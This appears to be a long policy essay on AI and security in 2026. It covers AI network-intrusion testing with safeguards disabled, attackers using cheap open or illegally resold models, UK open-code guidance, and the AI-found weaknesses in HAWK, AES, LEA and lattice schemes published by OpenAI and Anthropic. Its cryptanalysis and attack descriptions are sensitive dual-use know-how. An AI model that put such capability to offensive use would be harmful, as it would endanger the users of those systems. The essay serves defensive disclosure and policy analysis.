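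The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. A real company might have noticed the intrusion and shut it down. Repeating the test 12 times doesn't correct for the error if every run had the same extra access. Still, the older model's failures suggest that the network was difficult, and one mistake can't easily explain such a large improvement since April.

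The institute also switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Its technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), therefore warns that the results do not reflect the models' performance in public use. But for an open-weight model, a test without safeguards is more relevant, because users can try to remove them. A developer planning to publish the weights of a model that did this well on Zero Energy should assume that some attackers would have it in roughly the form the institute tested.

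### Attackers with cheap open models

Attackers already use weaker models. On November 24, 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) describes how attackers combine software designed for authorised security testing with cheap open models, or with closed models that they pay illegal resellers to access. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used to attack the European Commission in October.

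The NCSC found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with capabilities that a typical attacker could already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The agency thought that good security practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. The attacks are noisy, which makes them easy to detect, though future tools may be stealthier.

These findings complicate the marginal risk argument for open models. If marginal risk means new abilities, the open models in these attacks added almost none. But an attacker who can now examine a thousand companies a week instead of ten will do more harm with the same abilities. A developer assessing a release should therefore consider how much effort the model saves attackers and how many targets it lets them reach, as well as whether it can do something new.

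The report doesn't show how much of the rise came from open models, since the NCSC also blames resold access to closed ones. Without open models, some attackers would have paid the resellers and others might have given up. Keeping new bugs secret for longer would not have prevented many of these attacks, because the attackers used weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix.

### The British guidance on open code

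*AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*, guidance from the British government, addresses whether departments should keep publishing source code now that attackers can use AI to search it for flaws. It keeps openness as the default, and asks departments to make each publication a deliberate decision and to maintain what they publish.

The guidance is based on the view that attackers succeed mainly because systems have weaknesses that their owners are slow to repair. Publishing the code doesn't create these weaknesses, but it can help attackers find them sooner, and AI may increase that help. Attackers can also search for weaknesses without the published code, by probing the running service or analysing the compiled program. Closing the code would therefore slow some attackers but leave the weaknesses in place.

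Closing every repository would also have drawbacks. Staff might feel safer and put off repairs. Other departments could no longer reuse the code, nor could outside programmers spot mistakes in it. Reopening would become harder as teams grew careless about what they put in private code. If the code was previously public, attackers may already have a copy, so closing it may achieve little.

A department that publishes code must meet a minimum standard. The code needs a named owner, a monitored address for reports of flaws, and agreed deadlines for fixing serious ones. Automated tools must check for vulnerabilities and outdated components, and the repository must not contain passwords or other secrets. Departments must archive code that nobody maintains, and either shut down any service that still runs on that code or give the service an owner.

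A department can still close code if publication would create a "specific, credible route to harm". It must briefly explain in writing who the attacker is, what publication would add and how the harm could realistically happen. The exception must be narrow, time-limited and periodically reapproved.

The NCSC's November report supports the main argument. The attackers it describes exploited neglected weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected connection between systems, which a department could have whether or not its code was public. Silvanovich's account of patches also suggests that secrecy protects less than it used to, since attackers can quickly learn about a flaw from its patch.

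The figures on Anthropic's dashboard are harder to reconcile with the guidance. The company's models found thousands of likely flaws by searching open-source code, and maintainers had patched only about one in eight of those reported. An attacker with a similar model could search the same code. The figures show that many open projects would struggle to meet the standard of repair the guidance depends on. Anthropic has published no comparable figures for closed code, so these don't show that it is safer.

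The guidance describes the advantage that source code gives attackers as modest, and cites user research for its view of what drives the risk. A direct experiment would be more convincing. The AI Security Institute could have a model look for flaws in the same government services with and without their source code, then compare how many it found and at what cost. If the code cut the cost from $10,000 to $9,000, the guidance's default would look sound, but if it cut the cost to $100, departments would need to close more code or fix it much faster.

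The guidance also argues that defenders can use the same AI tools as attackers, but this is true only of departments that run the tools and have staff to act on the results. David Chismon, a senior technologist at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

The guidance is weakest on systems that fall below the minimum standard. A department may use the exception to close code only once a system meets that standard. This stops managers from hiding code when they should be paying for maintenance, but it also rules out temporary closure for the systems whose flaws will go unfixed longest. For code that has never been public, a department could reasonably delay publication until it had found an owner and fixed the serious flaws, with a set deadline for both.

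## OpenAI's published algorithms and its limits on code-breaking research

The mathematics that OpenAI published in October and November 2026 did not describe a flaw in a particular program, so there was no vendor OpenAI could warn first and ask for a repair. But some of the results concern calculations that codebreakers also perform, and by the end of November OpenAI had reportedly told its researchers to stop using its AI on problems whose solutions might break cryptography.

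### What OpenAI released

On October 6, OpenAI posted 722 papers by an unreleased model on GitHub, a website for sharing code. It had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model*. The average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

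Many of the proofs came with a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean proofs for 42% of the problems. By October 10, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. It published its prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten results. Readers received the finished proofs, and often a way to check them, but not the model that produced them. Later that month, Mistral did the reverse with Large 4, publishing the model and leaving users to produce their own results.

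In late October, OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how hard some problems are. *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics* (Moon, 2026) also mentions new results in physics. On November 24, OpenAI posted a 111-page paper on matrix multiplication.

### Faster Fourier transforms and matrix multiplication

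A Fourier transform turns a list of n numbers, such as samples of a sound, into n numbers that describe the frequencies in it. Computing each output separately takes about n² steps. The fast method that programmers have used since the 1960s repeatedly splits the list in half and takes about n log n steps. For a million numbers, it takes about 20 million steps instead of a trillion.

OpenAI's October algorithm needs slightly fewer than n log n steps. *The Mathocalypse*, by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), gives the count as n(log n)^0.9999999999999, "give or take some 9's". On a list of a million numbers, that formula saves far less than one step. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected that people who understood the ideas behind them would eventually find some. OpenAI improved on the algorithm within weeks. Andreas Maier reported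 in December that the company had reduced the time to about n√(log n) and proved that no method of the same standard type can do better. For a million numbers, the new formula gives about 5 million steps.

A faster transform could help the people who use cryptography as well as those who attack it. ML-KEM and ML-DSA, the post-quantum standards, already use a version of the transform to speed up their arithmetic. But they apply it to lists of only 256 numbers, so a method that is faster only on enormous lists would not speed them up.

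Matrix multiplication combines two square tables of numbers into a third. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps for n-by-n tables, so doubling n multiplies the work by eight. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two 2-by-2 tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applied repeatedly to larger tables, his method multiplies the work by seven each time n doubles, so it takes about n^2.81 steps. Later researchers lowered the exponent to just above 2.37 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication*).

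In October, OpenAI published a method for multiplying matrices with an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, for complex numbers. Its November paper proved that the exponent is exactly 9/4 in every number system. This result refuted an old conjecture that multiplying two large matrices takes barely more steps than writing out their entries, according to *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026).

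Outsiders quickly began to check and extend the work. Rafael Pass published an independent proof of the October method. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes rebuilding the November Lean proof and running it through two separate checking programs. Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on one of the problems OpenAI's model solved, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. She asked another OpenAI model, Astra, to reconstruct some of the paper's claims.

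Two other mathematicians found a result in the November paper that OpenAI had missed. To prove the limit on matrix multiplication, the model had first shown that circuits for checking whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that this settled a question open since the 1970s. The discovery was harmless, but it shows that OpenAI could publish a paper without knowing everything important in it.

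### The missing cryptography

The October release worried some leading cryptographers, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. Public-key encryption depends on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) had warned in September that AI might solve one of them.

Yet the release seemed to contain no cryptography. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) calls the subject "conspicuous by its absence" from OpenAI's list of 376 papers, a point Birch took from Aaronson's October post. 新智元's *美国CS教授发文：数学末日来了！人类千年数学殿堂被AI毁了* (2026) raised the same puzzle in retelling the post. Birch also repeats the post's report that, according to sources, AI companies had quietly begun testing whether their latest internal models could break important cryptographic protocols.

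The figure of 376 is probably a misreading of the numbers OpenAI gave to groups of papers, which run as high as 376 in Fortnow's *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Fortnow's catalogue mainly covers theoretical computer science and neighbouring fields, where cryptography would normally belong, but it has no heading for cryptography.

It does list results close to cryptography. One paper concerns factoring numbers exactly on a quantum computer, and RSA's security depends on factoring being hard. Another analyses the Thorp shuffle, a way of mixing cards that cryptographers have used to design ciphers for short values such as credit card numbers. Whether cryptography was absent therefore depends partly on how one classifies the papers. OpenAI's earlier *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026), published on August 1, names cryptography among its subjects.

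OpenAI may have withheld cryptographic results in October, or it may have given the model few cryptographic problems, or the model may have failed to solve them. The model solved about 9% of its 4,000 problems. If ten of these had been cryptographic and no harder than the rest, the model would have had about a 38% chance of solving none of them. With 40 such problems, the chance would have been 2%. Outsiders can't infer much from the absence of cryptographic results without knowing how many such problems OpenAI tried.

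In the December 5 joint statement, OpenAI dated its discovery of cryptographic weaknesses only to "recent months". The discovery makes deliberate withholding more plausible, but the statement doesn't connect it to the October papers.

### Mark Chen's instruction

On November 30, The Information's *OpenAI Tells Researchers to Steer Clear of Cryptography-Breaking Math* reported that Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, had recently told researchers to stop using the company's AI on mathematical or algorithmic problems whose solutions might break cryptography. Chen warned that a breakthrough could "melt the internet", according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Restricts AI Research Into Breaking Encryption*.

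Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Bans Crypto-Breaking Math Research, Warning a Breakthrough Could 'Melt the Internet'*, reports that The Information had seen an internal message in which Chen said such a breakthrough could do more damage than the flaws that had recently forced several websites to install emergency patches. He also wanted any such work kept "need-to-know". OpenAI declined to comment and has not publicly confirmed the instruction.

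The evidence for the instruction is one news organisation's account of an internal message, which other outlets have repeated. The account is good evidence that Chen sent that message or something like it, but the scope of the restriction is unclear. The need-to-know condition suggests that a small group may be allowed to continue the research, in which case "ban" is too strong a word. It is also unclear how long the restriction will last and who decides whether solving a problem might break cryptography.

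Chen's reasons are also partly inferred. OpenAI had already found weaknesses and was discussing them with the US government, so he was probably reacting to a real discovery. The report appeared the same evening Anthropic published work on lattice cryptography, but the timing alone doesn't show that the two are related.

### Restricting subjects or results

Chen's instruction restricts research by subject, before anyone knows what it will find. A developer can instead allow the research and decide what to publish after assessing each result. Anthropic did this when its model found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme. According to *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June 2026 and published the attack in July. The voluntary review system of the 1980s combined the two approaches, since the NSA chose which areas of research to cover and then judged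 individual papers.

A subject restriction has advantages when a flaw would take years to repair. A company can't leak an attack it never discovered. Once it finds one, the researchers know the attack, the model's records contain it, and each reviewer adds to the risk of a leak. The restriction is also quick to impose, whereas assessing a result takes scarce expertise.

But the weaknesses exist whether or not OpenAI looks for them. Suppose replacing a scheme takes five years, and each month there is a 3% chance that someone else will find a serious weakness in it. The chance that someone finds one before the replacement is complete is about 84%. If OpenAI had found the weakness first, it could have warned the government and given users a reason to start replacing the scheme earlier. The case for not looking is strongest when few others have a comparable model, and weakens as such models spread.

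Chen's instruction applies to OpenAI's own researchers. Customers can still study cryptography with the models OpenAI sells, although those models may refuse some requests. The restriction therefore matters mainly for unreleased models, which are the most likely to find something new.

### A worked example

In some attacks on ciphers, the codebreaker writes the cipher as equations whose unknowns are the bits of the secret key. Products of unknowns, such as xyz, make these equations hard to solve. The codebreaker can replace each different product with a new unknown, which makes the equations linear, and then solve them by elimination, as in school algebra.

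This greatly increases the number of unknowns, N, to about 2⁶¹ for a 128-bit key with products of up to 14 bits. Elimination takes about as many steps as multiplying two N-by-N matrices, so the attack takes about N^ω steps, where ω is the matrix multiplication exponent.

The table takes N = 2⁶⁰. It is an illustration and doesn't describe an attack on any particular scheme.

| Method | Exponent ω | Approximate steps |
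|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 3 | 2¹⁸⁰ |
| Strassen, 1969 | 2.807 | 2¹⁶⁸ |
| Best known before October 2026 | 2.37 | 2¹⁴² |
| OpenAI, 2026 | 2.25 | 2¹³⁵ |
| The conjecture that OpenAI refuted | 2 | 2¹²⁰ |

OpenAI's method cuts the estimate from 2¹⁴² to 2¹³⁵ steps, a factor of about 150. If a cipher's designer had promised that this attack would take at least 2¹⁴⁰ steps, the promise would no longer hold, even though OpenAI's paper never mentioned the cipher. The cipher's users would still be safe, because at 2⁶⁰ steps a second the attack would take more than a quadrillion years.

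Even the factor of 150 may not hold in practice, because N^2.25 leaves out a constant multiplier. If the new method took 1,000 × N^2.25 steps and the old one took exactly N^2.37, the new method would be slower at N = 2⁶⁰ and faster only when N exceeded about 2⁸³. Programmers don't use the methods with exponents near 2.37 because their constants are so large. They mostly use the schoolbook method or Strassen's. A fairer comparison may therefore be with Strassen's method, which the new one would beat at N = 2⁶⁰ if the new method's constant were less than about ten billion times Strassen's.

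Memory is another obstacle, because a full table with 2⁶⁰ rows and columns has 2¹²⁰ entries, far more than anyone could store. But most of the entries in such attacks are zero, and codebreakers have methods that skip the zeros. These methods take roughly N² steps times the number of nonzero entries in a row. With 1,000 nonzero entries per row, the total is about 2¹³⁰, which is lower than 2¹³⁵, so the new exponent would not change the best estimate for such a cipher.

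The November paper affects the estimates in two ways. Its result covers every number system, including the bits that ciphers use, whereas the October method was for complex numbers and did not automatically apply to ciphers. The paper also proves that the exponent can't fall below 9/4, so a cautious designer who had assumed an exponent of 2 now knows that this kind of elimination will always take more computation than that on very large tables.

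### Relevant results outside the subject

A reviewer who read Chen's instruction narrowly would have approved the matrix multiplication paper because it is about algebra. The same reviewer would probably have approved OpenAI's new algorithm for Subset Sum, the problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a target. Cryptographers based some early public-key schemes on this problem. The new algorithm takes about 2^(0.49n) steps for a list of n numbers, compared with about 2^(0.5n) for the previous standard method. With 256 numbers, this reduces 2¹²⁸ steps to about 2¹²⁵. The paper seems harmless because codebreakers already had faster methods for the random lists that cryptography normally uses, but a reviewer would need to know about those methods to judge it.

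The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is even more general. Under the hypothesis, any algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps, for some fixed c above zero, to solve problems with n yes-or-no unknowns and many short conditions that must all hold. OpenAI's proof shows that no such limit exists, however small c is. A codebreaker can write the search for a cipher's key as a problem of this kind. But if a cipher with a 128-bit key needed 10,000 unknowns, an algorithm that took 2^(cn) steps would be faster than guessing the key only if c were below 0.0128. The proof does not show whether such an algorithm would be fast enough to run.

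Chen's instruction can also be read broadly, since almost any advance in algebra, number theory or algorithms "might" help to break cryptography. Under that reading, OpenAI would have to stop much of the research it published in October, including work that affects security only by changing a theoretical estimate.

Either reading would stop useful defensive work. Cryptographers trust a scheme largely because skilled people have tried to break it and failed. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier, 2026) presents CryptanalysisBench, a set of 191 code-breaking tasks drawn mainly from four NIST competitions. The five models tested, including one with open weights, broke 65% to 86% of the schemes that people had already broken in practice, as well as 6 to 12 full-strength schemes for which no practical attack was known. If OpenAI couldn't run such a test on an unreleased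 model, it would have to release the model without knowing how well it breaks codes.

Cryptography research also includes building new schemes and proving them secure. Scientific American describes two groups of researchers who submitted proofs of the same result in quantum cryptography on the same day. Both groups credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. An instruction limited to problems that might break cryptography should allow such work, but a cautious researcher might still avoid it because proving a scheme secure often involves looking for attacks on it.

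### The difficulty of reviewing results

Reviewing each result would avoid many of these problems, but it can take a lot of work. If a cryptographer needed two days for each paper, one person would take almost six years to review all 722 papers in OpenAI's October release. Thirty cryptographers could finish in about ten weeks. Aaronson wrote the day after the release that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet.

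OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, from September, acknowledges that discoveries may have many applications and that responsible deployment is important beyond mathematics. AGMAI, the independent group that advised OpenAI on the release, has a narrower purpose. It advises AI companies on how to present and release results in the interests of mathematics and mathematicians. Its members include the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten. OpenAI's October announcement mentions rules for revisions and citations but no security review, though OpenAI may have carried one out privately.

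Such a review can start with the statements of the theorems. A cryptographer can read that a theorem lowers the matrix multiplication exponent from 2.37 to 2.25 and recalculate how much computation the attacks that depend on that exponent require. This would have taken much less than two days and caught the most obvious effects on security. It would have missed a useful technique in the middle of a proof, and OpenAI's own staff overlooked an important result of that kind in the November paper.

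## Attacks on cryptography that Anthropic published

Months before OpenAI restricted its code-breaking research, Anthropic was using its Claude models to look for weaknesses in cryptographic schemes. It published two sets of results and identified the targets in both. In July 2026 it released attacks on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard, and on a shortened version of AES, a cipher used almost everywhere. On November 30 it released four papers on lattices, one of which describes an attack on the kind of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

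### The symmetry in HAWK

In 2022 NIST asked for more signature schemes that could withstand a quantum computer. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* (2026) lists HAWK, the only one of the nine built on lattices.

HAWK starts with a very regular lattice and disguises it. The grid on squared paper is a two-dimensional example. The short arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1) generate the grid, but so do the longer arrows (2, 1) and (5, 3). The signer publishes the lengths of the long arrows and the angle between them, but keeps their coordinates secret. To forge signatures, an attacker looks for a combination of the long arrows that equals a short one, such as 3 × (2, 1) − (5, 3) = (1, 0). This is easy in two dimensions but very hard in the hundreds of dimensions that HAWK uses.

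HAWK's lattice has symmetries, just as squared paper looks the same after a quarter turn. Two cryptographers, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had proved that an attacker who found a suitable symmetry could search for short vectors in about half as many dimensions. They did not settle whether an attacker could find one, and said that their work did not affect HAWK at the time. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found such a symmetry.

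| Version of HAWK | Purpose | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after | Reduction in work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | A small version for codebreakers to practise on | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | 67 million times |
| HAWK-512 | Proposed for real use | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | 4.4 trillion times |
| HAWK-1024 | Proposed for real use, with more security | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | About 8 × 10³¹ times |

The drop from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸ operations is a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Anthropic's program takes about three hours and 42 minutes to recover a HAWK-256 key on a server with 96 processor cores. The same server would have needed about 28,000 years to perform 2⁶⁴ operations. After recovering the key, the program signs a message with it and confirms that HAWK's official software accepts the signature.

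Anthropic's claim that the attack halves HAWK's key strength is less exact, because the exponents in the table fall by 28% to 41%. HAWK's designers confirmed that the attack roughly halves the block size, the number of dimensions an attacker has to handle in the hardest part of the search.

Mythos Preview found, developed and checked the attack in about 60 hours, which cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's prices. The researcher who supervised it knew theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist. Several copies of the model worked together, and one made the key idea work after another had dismissed it as infeasible.

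The attack didn't endanger anyone's data. HAWK was still a candidate, so no production systems depended on it, and the versions proposed for real use were still impractical to break. At 2⁶⁰ steps a second, an attack taking 2¹⁰⁸ steps would last about nine million years.

### The withdrawal of HAWK

Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June. It also gave advance copies of its research to the US government and industry partners. On July 28 it published the attack and announced it on NIST's public mailing list. The designers therefore had between four and eight weeks' notice, less than the usual 90 days for a software flaw. They had no users to protect, so they needed the time mainly to check the mathematics and decide what to do.

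The security company Qtonic Quantum (2026) says an outside cryptographer reported within about five hours that the result was correct. The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public announcement. They could have restored its security by doubling its parameters, but HAWK's main attraction was its efficiency, and the larger version could not have competed with other schemes.

Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said three or four earlier attacks had come very close. Van Gent thought only one modest step had been missing. A human researcher reached similar results later the same week, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). This suggests secrecy would not have protected HAWK for long, although the researcher may have found the task easier if they already knew an attack existed.

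NIST also wants people to publish attacks on candidates. In the December 2025 *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, Liu (2025) encouraged cryptographers to attack the candidates and look for mistakes in their security proofs. A laptop could break SIKE, an earlier candidate, in an hour. If a developer withheld such an attack, NIST might adopt the scheme, and replacing it would then take years.

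### The attack on seven rounds of AES

AES encrypts data by scrambling it in repeated rounds, and the version with a 128-bit key uses ten. Cryptanalysts often attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Mythos Preview improved on an existing attack against a seven-round version.

The attacker computes forwards from the original data and backwards from the encrypted data, and uses a large stored table to find where the two calculations meet. At one stage of the earlier attack, the attacker had to try 256 possible values and look up each one. Mythos Preview devised a fingerprint that is the same for all 256 values, so the attacker needs only one lookup. The fingerprint takes longer to compute, but the model also found other ways to save time. Anthropic estimates that the whole attack is 200 to 800 times faster than before.

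The attack is still far from practical. The attacker must choose about 2¹⁰⁵ pieces of data and get the victim to encrypt all of them with the same key. At a trillion encryptions a second, encrypting them would take more than a trillion years. The attack also covers only seven of the cipher's ten rounds.

Outsiders can check the HAWK attack by running it, but nobody can run the AES attack in full. Anthropic tested the complete method on a small cipher that resembles AES and has a 24-bit key, then measured parts of the real attack and calculated the total from those measurements. Two of its researchers, neither an expert in cryptography, spent nearly a month gaining confidence in the result. Publication was a useful check on Anthropic's work because specialists were more likely to notice a mistake.

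Anthropic also published the model's reasoning and the researcher's prompts. The model at first responded that nobody could improve on the known attacks, and the researcher repeatedly told it to look for something new. This record could help someone search for attacks on a less-studied cipher, but the prompts are mostly encouragement, which an attacker could easily think of.

For another cipher, LEA, Anthropic announced the result before releasing the method. LEA has 24 rounds and belongs to an international standard for small, low-power devices. Mythos Preview broke 13 rounds in under an hour on a desktop computer, compared with about 2⁸⁶ steps for the best published attack. Anthropic said it needed more time to understand the result, and did not give security as the reason for waiting. Codebreakers could still learn from the announcement which cipher to examine and how much progress to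 expect. Announcing the result first was reasonable because LEA's other 11 rounds provide a margin of safety, but it would have been a poor way to handle an attack on all 24.

### Structured lattices

The November papers concern a shortcut that makes lattice cryptography more efficient. The equation b = As + e uses a public table A and small errors e to hide the secret s. If A has 512 rows and 512 columns, it contains 262,144 numbers. The smallest version of ML-KEM divides a table of this size into four square blocks and generates each block from 256 numbers, so it needs only 1,024 numbers to describe the whole table.

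Mathematicians call a lattice with this kind of pattern structured. The degree, n, is the size of each block, and the rank, k, is the number of blocks along one side of the table. In the smallest version of ML-KEM, n is 256 and k is 2. The pattern makes keys smaller and calculations faster, but cryptographers have long worried that it might help an attacker. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the best practical attacks essentially ignore the pattern.

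Anthropic's unreleased Claude models found a quantum algorithm that exploits the pattern. If the rank stays fixed, its running time grows quasi-polynomially, roughly as n raised to a multiple of log n. This is much slower than the exponential growth of earlier attacks, but an algorithm with slower growth can still require far more computation at the sizes people use.

The table below shows how this can happen if an older attack takes 2^(0.5n) steps and the new one takes 2^(20 × (log₂ n)²). These formulas are illustrations, not estimates for any real scheme.

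| Degree n | Older attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2¹²⁸ | 2¹²⁸⁰ |
| 1,024 | 2⁵¹² | 2²⁰⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2²⁰⁴⁸ | 2²⁸⁸⁰ |
| 8,192 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2³³⁸⁰ |

In this example, the new attack is faster at a degree of 8,192 but impractically slow at 256, the degree that ML-KEM and ML-DSA use. Both attacks take more computation at larger degrees, so the new attack is faster only against schemes that neither attack could break.

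The rank gives the standards some further protection. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels by adding blocks and keeping the degree at 256, and the computation the new attack needs rises very steeply with the number of blocks. FN-DSA, a signature scheme that NIST has not yet finished standardising, uses degrees of 512 and 1,024. Its designers have more reason to watch how the attack scales with degree, though both degrees are still far too small for the attack to be useful.

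Anthropic found no better way to attack mainstream lattice schemes with ordinary computers, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the pattern. According to Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, the other three papers strengthened the case for unstructured lattices. Engineers who lose confidence in ML-KEM could therefore switch to schemes based on unstructured lattices, if they accept larger keys and slower calculations.

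### From the drafts to the full papers

Anthropic released the lattice papers in stages:

1. On November 16 it sent drafts to independent cryptographers and the US government.
2. Over the next two weeks, reviewers worked out what the attack would cost against real schemes. They used AI models to make the attack as efficient as they could and to estimate its cost.
3. On November 30 Anthropic published all four papers, along with proofs in Lean. The reviewers published their own assessment the same day.

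The process resembles coordinated disclosure, but Anthropic did not wait for a fix. The two weeks gave reviewers time to determine whether anyone needed to act and to prepare an explanation for people who would ask.

News of the work leaked early, and by November 28 newspapers were reporting rumours that AI companies had made discoveries that could upend internet security. Then Charles Hoskinson, a cryptocurrency executive, posted a hash of the main paper's title on X so that he could later prove he had known it. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) recounts that another user, Michael DeBono, worked out the title with help from two AI models by hashing likely titles and looking for a match. Hoskinson could have prevented this by adding a string of random characters to the title before hashing it.

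The title was more alarming than the full paper. Aaronson first concluded from the title that some of the main post-quantum schemes were "not really 'post-quantum' at all". After Anthropic released the paper, he added an update (quoted in Tsai, 2026, *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms*) explaining that the computation required also grew exponentially with a power of the rank, so the effect on real encryption might depend on whether anyone could reduce that growth.

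Aaronson also asked why Anthropic hadn't released the paper as soon as the rumours started, since it posed no imminent threat. The question was fair, because people speculated during the delay about much worse discoveries, including a fast way to factor large numbers, and Anthropic could have corrected at least the rumours about its lattice work. But two weeks is a short time to review a new quantum algorithm, and a mistaken announcement would also have caused alarm.

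In April 2024 the cryptographer Yilei Chen published a quantum algorithm that, if correct, would have threatened lattice cryptography much more directly. On April 19 Chen announced a bug that he did not know how to fix. Hongxun Wu and Thomas Vidick had found the same bug independently, according to *A quick post on Chen’s algorithm*. Public review caught the error quickly, but only after the paper had alarmed the field. Anthropic's private review reduced the risk of a similar false alarm, and publication then let many more people check the work.

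The Lean proofs helped with part of this work, but people still have to check that the theorem in the Lean file matches the claim in the paper. Number 10's *AI Math Breakthroughs and the Reality of Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) notes that Anthropic published a list of the differences between the two. Reviewers must also calculate the computing resources the attack needs at the sizes in use, because a proof of how those needs grow does not give that figure.

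### The Cryptography Incident Review Group

Several people who saw the drafts belong to the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), which made its public debut that weekend. Its 21 members include Dan Boneh of Stanford, Matthew Green of Johns Hopkins and Chris Peikert of the University of Michigan. CIRG assesses advances in codebreaking and advises on how to prepare systems for a break, disclose it and tell those affected. It has no evident power to make a company publish or withhold anything.

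CIRG's first statement, *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), describes the scale of the attack as "galactic". Breaking even the smallest versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, a number with 302 digits. At 2⁶⁰ operations a second, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations would take 2⁹⁴⁰ seconds, and the universe is less than 2⁵⁹ seconds old. The group relied on AI for its calculation, so the estimate may be wrong, but the attack would still be useless even if the estimate were off by a factor of 2⁵⁰⁰.

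CIRG thought it reasonable to expect improvements to the attack soon, but did not know whether they would reduce the computation needed to break real systems. It advised organisations to continue moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break the older schemes with far fewer operations. It also recommended using the highest security level that each application can support, making schemes easy to replace, and standardising alternatives based on different mathematics.

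It also recommended combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, so that an attacker has to break both. Many systems already combine ML-KEM with an elliptic-curve scheme. This protects them if someone finds a way to break ML-KEM with an ordinary computer, but it would not help against an improved version of Anthropic's attack, because a quantum computer capable of running that attack could break the elliptic-curve scheme too. Protection against a quantum attack on lattices requires a second post-quantum scheme that isn't based on lattices, such as HQC, which NIST has chosen as a backup.

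It is fair to question CIRG's independence. Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced the group, though he said it was "not an Anthropic group". Otto (2026) pointed out in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* that the group's website did not explain how it chooses which discoveries to review or how it will publish its findings. Some members have industry affiliations, including IBM Research and the investment firm a16z, although all serve in a personal capacity. Anthropic decided who would see its drafts.

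None of this shows that Anthropic controls the group or influenced its assessment. The group's independence matters less for published work, because any cryptographer can read the lattice papers and challenge the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ figure. Ryan, who works at the security company Trail of Bits, and Cloudflare's *Post-quantum cryptography is still safe* (2026) separately concluded that the attack does not affect the sizes in use. If a company withheld an attack and let only CIRG examine it, outsiders would have to trust the group's judgement and would need to know how it chose its reviewers and handled conflicts of interest.

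CIRG also asked AI developers to report which systems resisted attack, which attacks they tried and how much effort they made. Such reports would be useful even when a developer found nothing. If a developer spent $100,000 running a capable model against a scheme and failed to weaken it, users would have some reason for confidence, but they would have very little if the model had run for only an afternoon. If developers publish only their successes, people cannot tell strong schemes from untested ones.

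### The case for publishing the lattice attack

Publication gave attackers almost nothing they could use. The attack requires a large quantum computer, which doesn't exist, and an attacker who had one would do better to use an older method. A US government source also described the work as theoretical (Constantin, 2026, *Kobeissi says Anthropic’s cryptography result is ‘very significant’*).

Defenders, by contrast, had decisions to make. NIST could reconsider how it measures the strength of its standards, finish FN-DSA more cautiously and give alternatives higher priority. Companies that had not yet chosen a scheme could plan for having to replace it. They could have done some of this after a vague warning, but cryptographers needed to see how the attack worked to judge whether a larger rank or a different kind of lattice would help.

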